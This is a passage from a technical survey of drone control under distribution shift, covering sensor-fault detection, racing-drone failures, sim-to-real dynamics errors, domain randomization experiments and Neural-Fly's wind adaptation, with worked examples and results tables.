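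The filter's own measure of uncertainty, P, doesn't reveal the fault either. As USAFA explains, the filter calculates P from its sensor model, which doesn't include the fault, so P stays small while the real error grows. But USAFA's worked example of a drifting satellite signal makes the drift look easier to detect than it is, because it assumes the innovation grows by the full amount of the drift. That would be true only if the filter didn't follow the drift at all.

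Lee and O'Laughlin's older aviation study, *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, simulated an aircraft whose measured distance to one satellite drifted at different rates. A drift of 2 m/s produced a clearly abnormal innovation (the difference between the measured and predicted distance). At 0.2 m/s or less, the innovation stayed within about one or two standard deviations because the filter absorbed the drift into its estimates of position and velocity error.

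Averaging the innovations themselves can expose such a drift, because healthy innovations cancel out over time and a constant lag does not, but this is slow. In the barometer example, the lag is 5 centimetres and the standard deviation of a single innovation is 50 centimetres. The average of n innovations has a standard deviation of 50/√n centimetres, so the lag reaches three standard deviations only after 900 readings. That takes three minutes, by which time the barometer is wrong by 9 metres. Lee and O'Laughlin tested a method that averages over 10 and 30 minutes. It detected a drift of 0.1 m/s after about 25 minutes, when the measured distance was wrong by about 150 metres. That delay may be acceptable for an airliner over an ocean, but it is longer than many small drones can fly.

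Redundant sensors offer another way to catch faults. PX4 can run several filters at once, each with a different combination of sensors, and use the one whose data are most consistent. An autopilot with two inertial units (gyroscopes and accelerometers) and two magnetometers, for example, can run four filters. Running several filters catches stuck and saturated sensors and sudden changes in bias. PX4's simpler single-filter mode switches sensors when data stop arriving but does not protect against incorrect data.

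### Saturated accelerometers and corrupted images in a race

Racing drones have several of these faults at once. In April 2025, a drone from TU Delft in the Netherlands won the main time trial at an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the system and its failures.

The 966-gram drone had one camera and an inertial unit, with no external positioning system, and reached 28 m/s. A neural network detected the square gates in each image, and the state estimator calculated the drone's position from the gates' corners and combined it with the inertial readings. A learned policy converted the estimated state directly into motor commands 500 times a second. The policy treated the estimate as exact, so it could not fly more cautiously when the estimate was poor. Simulated flights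 predicted the real lap times well but the crash rates less well, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the vision-based estimate.

The accelerometers could measure up to 16 g. Hard manoeuvres produced up to 7 g of thrust, and vibration pushed the total past the limit. The saturated readings were often erratic instead of staying at 16 g, which made them harder to detect. They quickly made the filter's estimate diverge, and the drone crashed several times.

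As a remedy, the team calculated the expected acceleration from a model of the drone and compared it with the measurement. If the two differed by more than 22 m/s², the filter used the model's acceleration instead and raised its uncertainty about position and orientation, which gave the camera more weight. With the controller that won the time trial, 2 of 4 flights succeeded without this correction and 3 of 3 with it.

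Seven flights are too few to show that the correction caused the improvement. Both crashes happened in the four uncorrected flights, but this would occur 29 per cent of the time if the correction had no effect and the two crashes fell at random among the seven flights. A replay of one crash is better evidence. When the team ran the recorded data through both versions of the filter, only the corrected version followed the drone's real path into the gate.

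The correction also depends on the model. A large difference between the model and the accelerometer doesn't show which is wrong. If a propeller broke, the accelerometer could be right and the model wrong, and the filter would then discard the more accurate source.

Under high thrust, the camera's long cables bent and touched other electronics, and the interference covered parts of the images with purple bars, shifted them vertically or left old pixels in place. Over 10 recorded flights, between 8 and 75 per cent of the images were corrupt. Two of those flights ended in crashes, and in one of them the camera failed completely. In the other, 75 per cent of the images were corrupt, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passing through one gate before it hit the next.

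Three checks kept most of the bad data out of the estimate. The gate-finding network usually found no gate in the corrupted parts of an image. The software then discarded corners that did not fit the expected pattern of gates, allowing for a common shift, rotation and change of size. Finally, the filter rejected positions too far from its prediction. This limit widened as the filter's uncertainty grew, so it could still accept a large correction from the first good image after a run of bad ones. The drone completed the two-lap course with half its images corrupt, although 10 flights with varying interference don't establish how much corruption it can tolerate.

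In effect, these checks turn corrupted data into missing data, which is often less harmful. *Learning to Fly* (2026) compared the two for drones that steer by a visual target. Visual noise reduced the reward of two learned policies by 25 and 27 per cent, and that of two conventional controllers by 37 and 39 per cent. Intermittent loss of the visual signal had little effect on any of the four.

### Realigning a camera after a crash

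A camera knocked out of alignment still takes sharp images, but the estimator converts them into positions using the old angles. An error of 2 degrees misplaces a gate 10 metres away by about 35 centimetres, and the openings in the race were 1.5 metres wide. Since the error affects every image similarly, an outlier check may not reject any of them.

The TU Delft drone had a flexible camera mount, and its angles often changed after an impact or repair. The team couldn't measure them precisely at the venue, so they used the gates, whose size, shape and place on the course they knew. After a crash, they flew the course with one of their more cautious policies. A program then searched for the camera angles that best explained the recorded images:

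1. It chose a set of camera angles and estimated the drone's path.
2. It calculated where each gate should appear in each image.
3. It compared these outlines with the gates that the network had found. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area that either outline covered, so a perfect match scored 1.
4. It averaged the scores over the flight and used the result to choose the next set of angles.

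In a test on real race data, Bahnam and colleagues started the search with each angle 2 degrees off a conventional calibration. After 40 tries, the average score had risen from 0.64 to 0.78, and all three angles were within about 0.6 degrees of the calibration. In ten simulated flights with random starting errors of up to 2 degrees, the remaining error averaged 0.14 degrees in pitch, 0.49 in roll and 0.71 in yaw.

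This procedure repairs the observation model without retraining the policy. It requires objects of known shape, which are available on a racecourse but not in a forest. It also requires data from a flight with the misaligned camera, so the cautious policy has to keep the drone flying despite the fault for long enough to collect that data.

### A policy that retrains itself during operation

MonoRace's engineers knew which quantity had changed. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia et al., 2026) proposes a method for policies that read the sensors directly and have to recover without an engineer or expert.

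The method uses an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. Each network receives a different random selection of the sensor readings, and the rest are masked. If one sensor fails, the networks that never used it are unaffected. If each of five networks has a 50 per cent chance of receiving any given reading, the chance that all five use the faulty sensor is about 3 per cent.

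Each network outputs an action and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. The method combines these outputs one at a time using the Kalman filter's correction formula, treating each new output as a sensor reading.

Suppose one network outputs a joint command of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and another, affected by a faulty sensor, outputs 0.8 with a variance of 0.09. The weight K on the second command is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1, and the combined command is 0.26. A simple average would have given 0.5.

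After every step, the method adjusts each network towards the combined command as its target, giving less certain networks a larger weight. In the example, the weights are 0.97 for the less certain network and 0.59 for the more certain one. Over time, the affected networks learn to produce suitable actions despite the faulty reading.

Lemmel and colleagues tested this only in simulation, on a four-legged walker and a two-legged runner. They first trained the ensembles on 50 recordings of an expert policy. Adding an offset of 0.1 to one of the walker's joint angles stopped it from walking altogether. During 100 episodes of further learning, ensembles whose networks received 50 or 70 per cent of the readings returned to near their original performance. An ensemble whose networks received all the readings did not recover, and neither did any ensemble with learning switched off. They ran each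 condition with three random seeds.

Recovery was only partial when a joint sensor failed completely and reported zero. In a third test, the noise in two of the runner's readings rose steadily to a standard deviation of 0.1, and the runner travelled further before collapsing when learning was on.

The walker could fail repeatedly while it learned, because the simulator started a new episode each time. A drone that loses control for even one episode will probably crash. The method also relies on networks having high uncertainty when their inputs are unfamiliar, but a network can be wrong with low uncertainty on such inputs. In that case, the updates would pull the healthy networks towards the error. Lemmel and colleagues leave tests with simultaneous faults in several sensors, and tests on a physical robot, to future work.

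### Leaving unreliable estimates out of the policy

Another approach is to train a policy that doesn't need the quantities most likely to be wrong. *REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi et al., 2026) does this for a soft-framed drone that survives flying into walls.

At 5 m/s, the impact reverses the drone's velocity within tens of milliseconds and briefly saturates its inertial sensors. The drone then rebounds at more than 4 m/s while PX4's filter still estimates a velocity near zero. An external camera system measures the rebound correctly, but the measurement differs so much from the filter's prediction that the filter rejects it. As on the hillside, the rejected sensor is working, but this time the cause is a wrong prediction. In every 5 m/s trial with the standard autopilot, these rejections lasted at least a second.

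Widening the test's limit is not an easy solution. The limit would typically have had to be 3.4 times as wide to accept the measurements, which would also admit glitches from the camera system in normal flight. In two trials where the filter did accept the measurements, it still corrected its velocity estimate too slowly for the drone to recover.

REFLEX therefore switches to a learned policy that uses no estimate of position, velocity, heading or height. Its inputs are the filtered accelerations and rotation rates, the estimated direction of gravity and its previous command. The gravity estimate remains usable because its error after an impact was typically only 5 degrees. While this policy levels the drone, the software resets the filter's position and velocity to the external measurements. It returns control to the normal autopilot once the filter and the measurements agree and the drone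 has settled.

REFLEX recovered from 19 of 22 wall impacts at about 5 m/s, compared with 1 of 14 for the standard autopilot. At about 3 m/s, where the standard filter's errors were smaller, REFLEX recovered from 9 of 11 impacts and the standard autopilot from 10 of 15. REFLEX's three failures at the higher speed came after the return to normal control, when the velocity estimate was wrong again or the check had missed an error in vertical speed. Hermeler and colleagues did not test a conventional recovery controller with the same filter reset, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the learned policy.

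In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a policy to control a drone whose sensor readings are sometimes invalid. The drone has reversible propellers and must take off from any position on the ground, including upside down. It measures its distance from the ground and optical flow, the apparent movement of the ground below. Both readings can become invalid while the drone is inverted or turning fast. The policy still receives them directly, each with a flag that states whether it is valid, and uses its memory of earlier readings to fill the gaps. In simulation, it succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 87 per cent for a version without memory.

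The real drone recovered in 10 of 10 attempts without a disturbance, 8 of 10 in wind and 8 of 10 with added weight. It drifted sideways by an average of 0.53 metres in the undisturbed flights. REFLEX's policy can't correct such drift because it has no position or velocity information. Zhao and colleagues report that their policy remains sensitive to poor optical flow, for example over plain or dimly lit ground, where a working sensor can give misleading readings. A validity flag helps only if the sensor's software can detect the bad reading.

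## Incomplete dynamics models and the sim-to-real gap

A drone with working sensors can still fly badly if it responds to commands differently from the simulated drone its policy trained on. Every simulator leaves something out, so this dynamics shift is present from the first real flight. It is a major cause of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on the real machine.

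### A typical training model

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained racing policies for two drones on a simple model. As in the standard model, each rotor's thrust is proportional to the square of its speed. Two further equations describe drag and motor lag. With u₁ to u₄ as the rotor speeds, v as the forward or sideways speed and d as a drag constant, they are:

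drag acceleration = −d v (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)

change in rotor speed per second = (commanded speed − actual speed) / τ

Drag is linear here, so it doubles when the drone's speed doubles. The last equation describes a first-order lag, in which a motor closes 63 per cent of the gap to its commanded speed in a time τ and 95 per cent in 3τ. Both drones had a τ of 0.04 seconds, so at 10 m/s they would travel 1.2 metres in the 0.12 seconds their motors took to close 95 per cent of the gap.

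The team fitted the constants to logs of manual flights. In the fit for the smaller drone, one rotor's effect on roll was 26 per cent weaker than another's. A model with four identical rotors would omit this difference.

Like the standard model, this one omits airflow between rotors and falling battery voltage. It also omits wind, the flexing of the frame and propellers, and any delay between a sensor reading and the resulting command. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, had to simulate the battery because their drone's electronics did not regulate motor speed, so the same command turned the rotors more slowly as the voltage fell. Since thrust is proportional to the square of rotor speed, a 5 per cent drop in speed reduces thrust by about 10 per cent.

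### Wrong parameters, missing terms and wrong timing

A model has a wrong parameter if its equation has the right form but one of its numbers is wrong. Suppose the true thrust is 10 per cent below the model's. A command that should make the drone hover then produces enough thrust to offset only 90 per cent of its weight, so the drone accelerates downwards at 0.98 m/s². Without correction, it falls 0.49 metres in the first second and almost 2 metres in two seconds.

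Feedback stops the fall but may not restore the height. To hover, this drone needs a command of 9.81/0.9, or 10.9 m/s², which is 1.09 m/s² above the usual hover command. If the policy adds 5 m/s² for every metre of lost height, the drone settles 22 centimetres too low. Unlike a policy without memory, a PID controller sums the height error over time, and it removes the remaining error because this sum keeps growing until the drone is back at its target.

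Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, used a detailed simulator to test a policy trained on a simple dynamics model. The policy hovered 13 centimetres from its target. When the simulator added a constant acceleration of 0.5 m/s² along each axis, the error rose to 33 centimetres, and at 2 m/s² it rose to 1.23 metres.

If the equation lacks a term, no choice of constants makes it accurate in all conditions. Suppose real drag grows with the square of speed and an engineer fits a linear model at 5 m/s. Between 5 and 20 m/s, the predicted drag increases by a factor of 4, but the real drag increases by a factor of 16. Bahnam and colleagues added a quadratic drag term for their faster racing drone. With their fitted constant, this term contributes 0.4 m/s² of deceleration at a forward speed of 10 m/s and 3.2 m/s² at 28 m/s.

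They also made thrust depend on the air flowing through and across the rotors. They added a term for how rotation around two axes affects the third, because the drone had a heavy battery at the front and a computer at the back. To measure this effect, they took off the propellers, threw the drone into the air with a spin, and recorded its gyroscope readings as it fell.

Timing errors can destabilize a drone even if every predicted force is correct. Suppose a controller commands a rotation rate of K times the tilt error, and the drone responds after a delay of d seconds. The error dies away only if K × d is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With K = 20 per second and a delay of 30 milliseconds, the product is 0.6 and the drone settles. With a delay of 90 milliseconds, the product is 1.8, and the oscillation grows because each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next swing. A policy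 trained without delay can easily learn corrections that are too strong for the real drone's delay.

Those two delays are realistic. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, measured a communication delay of about 90 milliseconds when a ground computer ran the policy, and less than 30 milliseconds when a computer on the drone did. They report that leaving this delay out of the simulator often led to fast oscillation or even loss of control. To match the delay, they used a step response:

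1. They commanded a sudden change in rotation rate on the real drone, with thrust at the hovering level, and recorded the response.
2. They gave the simulated drone the same command.
3. They delayed the simulated commands by a few control steps and adjusted the simulated rate controller until the size and timing of the two responses matched.

Delays also affect the state estimate. At 28 m/s, a drone moves 48 centimetres during a 17-millisecond camera delay. The estimator of Bahnam and colleagues therefore uses each image to correct the estimated state at the time the camera took it, then recalculates the subsequent motion from the inertial readings. In simulation with that camera delay, this method reduced the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.

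### Finding the error in flight logs

An engineer can look for these errors in a log by computing residuals, which are the measured accelerations minus the predicted ones. The model predicts the acceleration at each moment from the recorded velocity, orientation and rotor speeds. A single residual reveals little because it also includes sensor noise, but plotting thousands of them against thrust, speed, time and battery voltage can reveal a pattern.

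For example, suppose a model predicts a thrust acceleration of 10.9 m/s² in a hover and 32.7 m/s² in a hard turn, while the accelerometer measures 9.8 and 29.4 m/s². The residuals are −1.1 and −3.3 m/s², both 10 per cent of the prediction, which suggests that the model has the wrong thrust constant or mass. A residual of −1.1 m/s² in both cases would instead suggest an accelerometer bias.

| Pattern in the residuals | Likely explanation |
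|---|---|
| Proportional to thrust | Wrong thrust constant or mass |
| Opposes the motion and grows faster than speed | Missing quadratic drag |
| Grows during the flight for the same motor commands | Falling battery voltage |
| Appears when commands change sharply, then disappears | Wrong delay or motor lag |
| Keeps the same compass direction as the drone turns | Steady wind |
| Keeps the same direction relative to the drone's body | Accelerometer bias or a tilted rotor |

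Hovering data contain almost no information about drag, and the effect of falling battery voltage is hard to see in a short flight on a fresh battery. If a log records motor commands but not rotor speeds, it is harder to tell whether a thrust shortfall comes from a slower motor or a less effective propeller.

Data processing can also produce false patterns. Filtering out vibration delays the accelerometer signal, so comparing it with an unfiltered prediction would falsely suggest a timing error. Bahnam and colleagues avoided this by passing the predicted and measured accelerations through the same filter. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* avoids noisy acceleration measurements by predicting the drone's position, velocity and orientation one step ahead and comparing these with the next estimated state.

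Repeating a manoeuvre shows whether an error is predictable. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the drone's residual accelerations were largely the same whenever it was in a similar state, while the errors in its estimated position varied randomly from flight to flight. A correction based on the drone's state can therefore remove much of the error in the dynamics, but a simulator has to reproduce the estimation errors as random variation.

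### Swift's learned correction

Kaufmann and colleagues used these findings to build Swift, a racing drone that flew with its own camera and inertial sensors. Its simulator was already more detailed than the simple model above. It included aerodynamic forces fitted to data from the racetrack, the battery, and a copy of the low-level controller that predicted motor commands to within 1 per cent. The team then corrected the remaining errors in several steps:

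1. They trained a first policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes.
2. This policy flew the real course three times, about 50 seconds in total, while an external camera system measured the drone's exact motion.
3. For 800 to 1,000 moments in these flights, they calculated the residual acceleration and stored it with the drone's state and thrust command.
4. They added a correction to the simulator. For each simulated state and command, it found the five most similar recorded ones and used the average of their residuals.
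5. They fitted a separate, random model to the errors in the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation.
6. They trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. A second round of data collection and training changed the policy very little, so 50 seconds of flight data was apparently enough for this drone on this course.

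In simulated tests, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives: a policy trained only on simple dynamics, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller following the theoretically fastest path. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy state estimates, Swift finished but none of the others completed a lap. The comparison favoured Swift because only Swift had used real flight data. When the team gave the others its model of the estimation errors, they improved, but only Swift finished reliably. This second test used simple dynamics, so it doesn't show how they would have done with equally good data on the drone's forces.

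The correction is valid only in a narrow range of conditions. The method averages the residuals of the five nearest recorded states, even if they are very different from the present one. The recordings also came from one type of drone on one course, so a different propeller or much faster flight would require new data.

### What replaced Swift's method

Newer systems have moved away from Swift's separate round of corrective training. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), who include two of Swift's developers, use a simulator that incorporates real flight data from the start. Their policy flies the real drone without further training. During training, they varied the constants for thrust, torque, drag and resistance to rotation by up to 10 per cent and the mass by up to 5 per cent, and added a random delay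 of up to 40 milliseconds.

The policy completed all 13 of its solo trials. Its best time for three laps was 16.07 seconds, compared with a human champion's best of 17.11 seconds in the same format. Unlike Swift, these drones received their positions from an external camera system, so the result is better evidence about the dynamics model than about complete racing systems. The simulator also roughly modeled the air that one drone pushes down onto another, but it did not separately model airflow between a drone's own rotors.

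Pan and colleagues update the correction during flight. They calculate the same kind of residual acceleration as Swift, but fit it with three small neural networks to the last 2 to 5 seconds of flight. They add the networks' average prediction to a simple model and retrain the policy on the result every 5 seconds. In a simulated hovering test with a constant sideways push, a policy trained on the corrected simple model performed about as well as one trained on a detailed model with the same correction, and training was twice as fast. A learned correction can therefore replace some of the detailed model's hand-written terms, at least in a limited task like hovering.

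Correcting only the acceleration is less effective at high speed. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* also corrects the drone's rotation rates, which reduced tracking errors in fast simulated flight. On a real drone, the method raised the top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flying. It learns only from the manoeuvres the drone performs, so the model remains poor near the limits of what the drone can do.

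### How domain randomization works

Domain randomization trains a policy on many simulated versions of a machine, with randomly varied properties, to produce a policy that can tolerate an inaccurate model. An engineer estimates each constant and chooses a range around it. At the start of every simulated flight, the program draws new values from these ranges. For example, with 20 per cent randomization and an estimated thrust constant of 10, it draws a value between 8 and 12. The policy usually doesn't receive these values, so it has to learn actions that work reasonably well for all of them.

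This reduces speed because the policy has to leave a margin for weaker versions of the drone. In Ferede and colleagues' fitted model of the smaller drone, the maximum thrust acceleration is about 57 m/s². In a level turn, this leaves about 56 m/s² sideways after supporting the drone's weight. If the thrust were 30 per cent lower, only 39 m/s² would remain. The maximum speed in a turn of fixed radius is proportional to the square root of the sideways acceleration, so the weaker drone has to fly the turn 17 per cent more slowly. A policy that can't distinguish the two versions has to fly both at a speed the weaker one can reach.

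Randomizing a simulator's constants doesn't add missing terms to its equations. Some value of a linear drag constant may match the true drag at one speed, but no value gives the right change in drag as the drone accelerates. Randomization still helps if it discourages the policy from relying on exact predictions.

### Two drones and four levels of randomization

Ferede and colleagues tested how much randomization a racing policy needs. They used two quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. The 3-inch quadcopter had about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the other, less than half the pitch response, and motors that spun about 50 per cent faster.

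For each of the two drones, they trained four policies, with 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent randomization around the drone's fitted constants. They also trained a ninth, general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. Every policy was a small network that read the drone's current state and commanded the motors directly, and each trained for 100 million simulated steps. The course was a figure of eight with seven gates, each 1.5 metres wide.

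Each policy first flew 1,000 simulated runs on each drone. The specialized policies crashed in at most 2 per cent of runs on their own drone, but in 99.8 to 100 per cent on the other. Even 30 per cent randomization was not enough, because the two drones' parameter ranges did not overlap. The thrust constant, scaled by maximum motor speed, ranged from 10.0 to 18.6 for the smaller drone and from 19.0 to 35.2 for the larger one. The general policy crashed in 5.4 per cent of runs on the smaller drone and 1.2 per cent on the larger one.

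Each policy that had worked in simulation then flew the real drone three times for 12 seconds, starting with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one. An external camera system helped measure the drone's position. The team also simulated each flight from the same starting conditions.

| Policy | 3-inch: gates in three real flights | 3-inch: simulated gates | 3-inch: mean real speed | 5-inch: gates in three real flights | 5-inch: simulated gates | 5-inch: mean real speed |
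|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5, 5, 7 | 46 | 6.5 m/s | 8, 13, 8 | 59–60 | 7.3 m/s |
| 10% | 39, 39, 38 | 46 | 7.1 m/s | 46, 47, 46 | 58 | 8.7 m/s |
| 20% | 36, 35, 35 | 43 | 6.5 m/s | 48, 49, 48 | 58 | 8.1 m/s |
| 30% | 37, 37, 37 | 41 | 6.4 m/s | 42, 42, 41 | 48 | 7.0 m/s |
| General | 31, 31, 31 | 42 | 6.4 m/s | 46, 46, 46 | 53 | 7.8 m/s |

The policies trained without randomization were the fastest in simulation but failed after a few gates in reality. Those trained with 10 per cent randomization completed their flights and had the highest mean speeds. Increasing randomization from 10 to 30 per cent lowered the mean speed by about 10 per cent on the smaller drone and 19 per cent on the larger one.

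The number of gates passed doesn't fall as steadily as speed, because it also depends on the path the drone takes. On the larger drone, the 20 per cent policy flew more slowly than the 10 per cent policy but passed more gates. On the smaller drone, the general policy flew as fast as the 30 per cent policy but passed six fewer gates.

The results hardly changed as the batteries drained, even though the training model did not include voltage. The 10 per cent policy on the smaller drone averaged 7.13 m/s on a full battery and 7.05 m/s on a nearly empty one. The policy's margin was apparently large enough to make up for the lost thrust.

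Three similar flights show that a given policy behaves consistently, but not that another training run would produce an equally good policy. The experiment also tested no randomization levels between 0 and 10 per cent, so it is unclear how little would have been enough.

Ferede and colleagues also tried to help the general policy distinguish between drones by adding recent actions, recent states or even the true model constants to its inputs. None of these clearly improved training, and the team suggests that longer training or different settings might be necessary. The RAPTOR network, by contrast, adjusts to each drone through its memory.

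### How much randomization is enough

A policy trained with randomization can fail abruptly when conditions fall outside the randomized range. Pan and colleagues tested DATT, an existing controller that combines such a policy with an estimate of the current disturbance. Its training included random accelerations of up to 1 m/s² along each axis. Under a constant disturbance of 0.5 m/s² per axis, DATT followed a simulated circle with an average error of 4 centimetres, compared with 13.5 centimetres for the policy retrained in flight. At 2 m/s², DATT crashed on both test courses, while the retrained policy kept flying, with an average error of 35 centimetres on the circle.

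Some drones fly well without randomization of their physical constants. Sun and colleagues measured their motors and propellers on a test stand, calculated the drone's resistance to rotation from a digital model, and matched the delay as described above. They report that policies for hovering, landing, path tracking and racing then worked on real drones without randomized constants. Swift didn't randomize these constants either.

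The type of command may explain why the policies of Ferede and colleagues failed without it. Swift and the drones of Sun and colleagues keep the conventional rate loop beneath the policy. This loop corrects much of the rotation error that a weak motor causes. The policies of Ferede and colleagues command each motor directly, so the network itself has to compensate for the imbalance. None of these experiments varied only the type of command, and the teams also differed in how carefully they measured their drones.

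Bahnam and colleagues also commanded the motors directly and used wider ranges. Five of their six competition policies trained with variations of mostly 40 to 50 per cent. The fastest used 45 per cent for many constants but only 15 per cent for the thrust constant and the maximum motor speed. Narrowing these two ranges made sense for a fast policy because they determine how much thrust is sure to be available in a turn.

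During the fastest lap, the measured forces, torques and motor speeds often differed substantially from the model's predictions. The differences were mostly within 30 per cent but sometimes larger, and the drone still completed the lap. Bahnam and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy randomization prepares a policy for effects missing from the model. The evidence is weaker than it may seem, because 30 per cent was the range they used for testing, and this policy had trained with wider ranges for most constants. A drone can also survive a brief deviation more easily than a constant that stays wrong for the whole flight.

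The team's simulator predicted lap times better than crashes because randomizing the dynamics doesn't cover errors in the state estimate. Every policy succeeded in about 90 per cent of its 100 simulated runs, in which all constants were varied by up to 30 per cent. In real flights, the most cautious policy succeeded in 88 per cent of 43 attempts, but the policy that won the time trial succeeded in only five of seven because the accelerometer saturated.

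## Unseen environmental conditions

A drone with working sensors, an accurate model and undamaged parts can still fail in surroundings that its training data did not include. Wind, nearby ground and thin air change the forces on the drone, which is a dynamics shift. Rain, darkness and bare ground change what working sensors report, and a new arrangement of obstacles produces accurate readings of scenes that are new to the policy. A controller can often measure an unexpected force and cancel it within seconds, but it can't recover information that its sensors never collected.

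### Air density, ground effect and wind

Thin air is the simplest case. At a fixed rotor speed, thrust is proportional to air density. In the standard atmosphere, density falls from 1.225 kg/m³ at sea level to about 1.01 kg/m³ at 2,000 metres, so a rotor produces 18 per cent less thrust at the same speed and must turn 10 per cent faster for the drone to hover. This has the same effect on the controller as a wrong thrust constant, so randomizing that constant in training can prepare a policy for thin air.

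Ground effect is extra thrust close to a surface, which slows the air that the rotor pushes down. For a single helicopter rotor of radius R at height z and constant power, a standard formula gives:

thrust near the ground / thrust in open air = 1 / (1 − (R/4z)²)

Ground effect increases a rotor's thrust by 7 per cent at a height of one rotor radius and by less than 2 per cent at two. The formula that gives these figures is only a rough guide for four rotors whose airflows interact. A policy that never flew low in training may float above the pad when it tries to land. But height is part of the state, so a simulator can include ground effect as a fixed function of height, and a policy trained in that simulator no longer faces this shift when it lands.

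Wind is harder to include because it isn't part of the drone's own state. The same velocity, tilt and motor speeds produce different forces in calm air and in wind. Drag grows with the square of the drone's speed relative to the air. For the 2.59-kilogram drone simulated in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026), this gives a force of 0.2 newtons in a 3 m/s wind and 3.4 newtons in a 12 m/s wind. The stronger force is 13 per cent of the drone's weight, and the drone has to lean 7.5 degrees to hold its position against it. If it stayed level, it would initially accelerate downwind at 1.3 m/s².

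### Separating the wind from the drone's motion

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) divided the problem into a part that a network can learn in advance and a part that the drone has to estimate in flight. An earlier system from the same group at Caltech combined similar ideas but flew no better than conventional controllers. Neural-Fly outperformed them, and researchers working on wind still compare their results with Neural-Fly's.

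The method keeps a conventional controller and adds an estimate of the residual force f:

f ≈ φ(x) a(w)

Here x is the drone's state and w is the wind. The network φ maps the state to a set of basis functions, which are the same in every wind. The coefficients a weight these functions for the current wind.

Simple drag shows why such a split can work. Suppose a drone flies at speed v into a headwind w, and drag is c times the square of the relative speed:

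c(v + w)² = c × v² + 2cw × v + cw² × 1

The basis functions v², v and 1 don't depend on the wind, and the coefficients c, 2cw and cw² don't depend on the drone's speed. With c = 0.02 and a headwind of 4 m/s, the coefficients are 0.02, 0.16 and 0.32, and a drone flying at 5 m/s experiences 1.62 newtons of drag. In a stronger wind than any in the training data, 2cw and cw² take new values, but the basis functions still apply. Real airflow around four rotors is much more complicated, so O'Connell and colleagues had a network learn the basis functions from data.

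A 2.6-kilogram quadrotor flew along random paths in a wind tunnel for two minutes in each of six steady winds between 0 and 6.1 m/s. The 12 minutes of flight produced 36,000 measurements of the residual force.

The recordings contained a trap, because the wind had changed the inputs as well as the forces. A drone leans into the wind, so steep tilts were more common in the recordings from stronger winds. A network could learn to recognize each wind by its typical tilt and memorize the force that went with it. It would then predict a wind force whenever the drone leaned for another reason, such as a fast turn in still air. The training program therefore repeated these steps:

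1. It picked one of the six winds and drew two separate batches of data from it.
2. It calculated the coefficients that best fitted the first batch.
3. It adjusted φ so that the same coefficients gave better predictions for the second batch.
4. It penalized φ if a second network could tell from φ's output which wind the data came from.

The fourth step moves information about the wind from φ to the coefficients, which the drone can update. Training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

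### Updating the wind estimate in flight

During flight, φ stays fixed and the drone changes only its estimate of the coefficients, written â:

rate of change of â = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs

The first term slowly pulls the estimate back towards zero and keeps the method stable even when the motion isn't varied enough for the data to determine every parameter (that is, without persistent excitation). The second term corrects the difference between the predicted force φâ and the measured residual force y, with R giving noisy measurements less weight. The third term corrects tracking errors through s, which combines the errors in velocity and position. The matrix P sets the size of both corrections and, as in a Kalman filter, is large when the coefficients are uncertain.

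In one dimension with φ = 1, suppose the drone predicts a push of 1 newton but measures 3, and s is 0.2. With λ = 0.1, P = 1 and R = 0.5, the three terms are −0.1, +4 and +0.2. The estimate therefore rises at 4.1 newtons per second, or about 0.08 newtons per update, since the controller updates 50 times a second. The controller subtracts the predicted force φâ from its command, so the drone leans further into the wind as the estimate rises.

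O'Connell and colleagues prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it reaches a limit. That limit grows with the measurement noise, the speed at which the wind changes, and the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce. Unfamiliar conditions mainly affect that part of the force. The proof guarantees good tracking if φ's basis functions still suit the new wind, which only a flight test can establish.

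### Flying in winds stronger than those in training

The drone flew a figure of eight, 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, six times in each wind. O'Connell and colleagues compared Neural-Fly with a conventional controller that sums its past errors, and with two methods that estimate the missing force directly from recent measurements, INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) and L1 adaptive control. They also tested two variants of Neural-Fly. One replaced the network with constant basis functions, and the other used a network trained on a different drone that weighed 1.4 kilograms. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. Only the first two winds are within the training range.

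| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly, constant basis | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, other drone's network | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

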